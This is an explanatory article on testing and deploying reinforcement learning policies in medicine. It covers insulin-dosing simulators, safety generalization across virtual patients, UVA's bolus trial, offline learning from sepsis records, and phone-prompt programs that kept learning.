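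In 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of certain insulin treatments, which lets developers go from simulation to a human trial. In *A dual mode adaptive basal-bolus advisor based on reinforcement learning*, Sun, Jankovic and colleagues (2019) tested their learner on an "FDA-accepted population of 100 adults" over three simulated months. The FDA's acceptance of the simulator does not mean that it has approved the policies that do well there.

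Exercise, emotions and hormones also affect glucose in ways that are hard to simulate. Rayhan Lal, a Stanford researcher who has type 1 diabetes, told a conference in March 2026 that exercise remains the greatest challenge for fully automatic insulin delivery, as Close Concerns' *ATTD (Advanced Technologies and Treatments in Diabetes) 2026* (2026) reports.

### Safe for one virtual patient, unsafe for the next

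A policy can fail on new patients even when the simulator's equations are exactly right. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested this in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using eight standard methods that enforce a cost budget during training. They built their own simulator on the UVA/Padova equations and extended it to type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. At each step the policy recommended a meal, a *bolus* (a single dose of insulin) or both, and the simulated patient might not follow the advice.

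Kwon and colleagues trained separate policies for children, adolescents and adults, and for type 1 diabetes, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. Each policy trained on one virtual patient, in runs of one day. They then ran each policy on nine other patients for seven simulated days, with no further training.

They measured the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a risk index that averages

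$$r(G) = 10\,\big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big)\big]^2$$

over the run. The formula gives about the same risk to a glucose of 50 as to one of 250, so being 20 below the range counts as much as being 70 above it. The aim was to spend more than 80% of the time in range with a risk index below 5.

Seven of the eight methods met both targets on their training patients, but all seven missed both on the new patients. Their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or roughly two to three hours a day, and their risk index rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. The eighth method, PCPO, never learned to control glucose.

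Kwon and colleagues then added a learned filter. Its core is a network that forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each candidate action. The network has learned $K$ typical curves of how glucose changes, and it forecasts the level $h$ steps ahead as

$$\hat G_{t+h} = G_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_k(h),$$

where $g_k(h)$ is the change along curve $k$. The program chooses the weights $w_k$ so that the same formula fits the patient's own recent history. If one curve falls steeply and another gently, a patient whose glucose has been falling at a middling rate gets a mixture of the two. The filter can thus adapt to a new patient without any retraining, while the task policy stays as it was.

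The table gives the average time in range without the filter, and the percentage points that the filter added on new patients:

| Method | Training patient | New patients | Gain, type 1 | Gain, type 2 with pump | Gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
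| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

The filter recovered most of what the policies had lost for CPO, CRPO and PPO-Lag, but little for CUP. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, it made glucose swing more widely under three of the methods, even though time in range improved.

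A simpler filter with fixed rules often did worse than no filter. It answered high glucose with a large dose, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which pushed it up again. But the fixed rules could do better than the learned filter when the task policy was very poor, because the learned filter does not strictly forbid anything. It lowers the probability of actions that look dangerous and leaves the rest to the policy. If the policy gives a risky dose a probability of 0.9 and a safe one 0.1, and the filter divides the weight of the risky dose by 20, the policy still chooses that dose about 31% of the time. (The 20 is illustrative.)

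The filter also has a gap between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where one would least want it. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and makes the patient eat sugar. At 80 and above, the filter uses its forecasts. Kwon and colleagues switched the forecasts off in between because small errors there had repeatedly led to patients being given sugar they didn't need. A patient at 75 therefore depends on the task policy and on the simulator's own limits on what a patient will accept.

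They proved a guarantee against low glucose. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the network never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ during the forecast. Then an action that passes a threshold of $70+\varepsilon$ keeps glucose at 70 or above with at least that probability. Their threshold of 80 allows an $\varepsilon$ of 10 mg/dL. The network's average error was only 2.8, but the guarantee depends on rare large errors. Real sensors also add error. At the same conference in March, the diabetes researcher Viral Shah said sensors accurate to within about 15 mg/dL are sufficient for people with diabetes, but an error of that size would exceed the 10 mg/dL margin.

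The patients and the records used to train the forecasting network were all simulated. The study is strong evidence that meeting a safety limit on one patient does not reliably predict meeting it on another, since the gap appeared even though every patient was simulated with the same kind of equations. It is much weaker evidence that the filter would protect real people, who don't follow those equations. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) also caution, in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, that a good average over a group may conceal dangerously low blood sugar in its most vulnerable members.

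### A trained policy in a real insulin pump

In 2025, UVA began testing a reinforcement learning policy on people with type 1 diabetes. UVA's existing controller, AIDANET, runs on a phone, reads a glucose sensor and commands an insulin pump. One part gives a bolus automatically around meals, so users don't have to announce them. The trial (NCT06728059) replaced this part with a version trained by reinforcement learning. According to the registry entry, as reproduced in Syfrah (2024), the new version looks for patterns in the past three days of glucose and insulin, while the old one uses only the last 30 minutes.

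The researchers planned to study 16 adults for three weeks each. Participants first used the ordinary AIDANET at home. They then stayed at a hotel, where they used the ordinary and new versions in random order, each for 18 hours from 6 p.m. to noon. These sessions covered dinner, the night and breakfast, and the main outcome was time in range during them. In the third week, participants used the new version at home while the researchers monitored them remotely. The trial excluded anyone who had had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the past year. Each participant also needed a companion who knew the emergency procedures and lived with them or within about 30 minutes of them.

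UVA (2025) credits the researcher Ali Tavasoli with helping to tune the new module and producing the computer simulation that helped win FDA approval. This strongly suggests that UVA trained the policy on simulated patients, though it does not say so outright. The registry entry also describes the module as already trained, with no plan for it to explore on the participants.

No results from the first trial seem to have appeared by December 2026. UVA has since registered a larger trial of AI bolus priming. According to its registry entry, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, 50 participants will use the AI version for four weeks, and ordinary AIDANET and a standard controller for two weeks each. The trial is due to finish in April 2027. UVA's decision to continue suggests that the first trial revealed no obvious danger. But even if none of 16 participants had a serious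 event, that would be compatible with a true rate as high as 17%, by the formula for clean test records.

Other neural networks have already controlled insulin pumps in human trials, but they imitated controllers that doctors trusted. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a small trial in which a network kept participants' glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the original algorithm, while using a sixth of the computation. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a pilot with six adults in which 99% of another network's small doses differed from the original controller's by less than 0.032 units. Such close imitation makes unexpected behavior unlikely, but it also gives the network little opportunity to discover a better treatment.

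### Learning from medical records

Hospitals have millions of records of what doctors did and what happened next, and a program can learn from them without treating any patients. The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, used records from American intensive-care units. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. Every four hours, their program chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure, giving 25 possible actions. The reward depended on whether the patient survived. In a second set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the program would have chosen.

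Better doses could explain this result, but so could unrecorded differences in how ill the patients were, as in the earlier example of the two treatments. Doctors give the most blood-pressure medication to the patients closest to death, so patients on low doses may have survived more often because they were less ill.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) set out questions for such studies in *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, including whether the program had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions and how many records are relevant to the new policy. That number can be tiny. If doctors agreed with the program half the time, independently, at each of the 18 decisions made over three days, only one patient in about 260,000 would have received its treatment from start to finish. Importance weighting does not avoid this problem, because it places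 nearly all the weight on a few patients. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) looked at the program's advice for individual patients and questioned whether it made clinical sense.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) later defined four situations in which a dose would clearly be hazardous. In three of the four, the program recommended hazardous doses less often than doctors had given them in the records, and retraining it with extra penalties made it safer still. This is useful evidence about gross errors, but it also comes from records, and only a prospective trial could show that following the program's advice saves lives. Rim describes another approach to sepsis that penalised actions with little support in the data and so avoided extreme recommendations. This makes the policy more cautious, but it cannot correct for severity of illness that nobody recorded.

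Records of insulin treatment are easier to learn from, because glucose responds within hours and a sensor measures it. Researchers at the University of Bristol trained policies on recorded dosing decisions, partly because trial and error would be dangerous for real patients, according to lead author Harry Emerson. The Engineer reports that their policies outperformed a widely used commercial controller and kept children's glucose in the target range for an extra hour and a half per day. The records and the 30 test patients again came from the UVA/Padova simulator.

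In *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used hospital records to fit a model of how patients respond to insulin, then trained their program, RL-DITR, in that model. Dyna-SAuR trains its filter in a similar way, but for a walking robot rather than patients. They compared RL-DITR's doses with those of doctors and then gave 16 hospital patients insulin according to its recommendations. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and no patient had severe low glucose.

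RL-DITR therefore reached real patients without a simulator built from physiological equations. However, the trial had no comparison group, and hospital patients often improve anyway because they eat regular meals and nurses give every dose on time. RL-DITR had also finished learning before the trial began.

### Trials in which the policy kept learning

The clearest cases of online learning with real participants involve phone messages. Oralytics, a program that encourages toothbrushing, decided twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its first trial, in which about 80 dental patients took part for 70 days each. An electric toothbrush measured how well people brushed, and the reward was this measurement minus a penalty for prompts likely to become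 a nuisance. The program updated its policy weekly with data from all participants.

The program kept the probability of sending a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, whatever it had learned. Over 140 decisions per person, it would still send about 28 prompts to someone they never helped and withhold about 28 from someone they always helped. This slightly reduces performance, but the program keeps collecting data on both options, and the researchers can later use the recorded probabilities to work out whether prompts helped.

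The team mostly monitored the software. Automatic checks looked for missing data, failed updates and unsent messages, and a phone that lost contact with the server followed a schedule it had received earlier. Oralytics needed no safety critic because neither of its two actions could injure anyone. At worst, a participant would become annoyed and ignore or delete the app, as Gazi and colleagues warn.

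HeartSteps, an earlier program, chose five times a day whether to suggest a short walk. A message could be dangerous in one situation, so the designers set a fixed rule that the app would send no suggestion while its user seemed to be driving. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) had the program update its policy every night.

### Severity and freedom to learn

In these cases, policies that could kill someone with a wrong action were either frozen before they were used on patients or never used on patients at all. The policies that kept learning could at worst annoy people. This may be because a frozen policy can be tested, and rules for devices that change also favour tested versions, though some systems don't fit this explanation.

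Commercial and experimental insulin controllers adapt while people wear them. AIDANET has a module that adjusts dosing to each user's recent glucose responses. The company MiniMed is developing an algorithm, Vivera, that changes its corrections when a user's glucose is persistently too high or too low. Close Concerns also reports a trial with 16 adults with type 2 diabetes in which a controller could adjust only the background dose of insulin. Time in range rose by about 20 percentage points to 67%, with no increase in low glucose. Insulin is as dangerous here as in the simulations, but these systems change a few numbers inside a controller that engineers understand. They raise a dose because glucose has been too high, and don't try an unfamiliar dose just to see what it does. AIDANET also keeps the core safety protections of earlier controllers.

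Some trials of treatments for critically ill patients are an even harder test, because a wrong choice could be fatal. REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care, randomly assigned people with severe pneumonia to treatments and used the results so far to raise the odds of assigning the treatments that were doing better. This is online learning with one decision per treatment instead of a long sequence of decisions. The trial was acceptable because doctors considered every option reasonable and did not know which was best. An independent board also monitored the results and could recommend stopping.

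Even a suggestion to exercise, which is harmless to most people, may be wrong for someone exhausted or severely depressed. Rim's proposed system therefore hands over to a clinician when a patient reports suicidal thoughts, and updates its predictions offline so that its behaviour doesn't change suddenly during treatment. In his simulation of 100 depressed patients, a policy without safety limits caused adverse events in more than half of the runs.

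The harm a wrong action could do is therefore only part of the explanation. The systems that kept learning chose from actions that people had approved beforehand, because the actions were trivial, because doctors considered each one defensible, or because fixed limits kept every change small. None of them used a learned filter to decide, during treatment, which unfamiliar actions a patient could survive. For an insulin policy to explore freely, a filter like the one Kwon and colleagues built would have to make that decision, and the forecasts it needs are least certain for a new patient.
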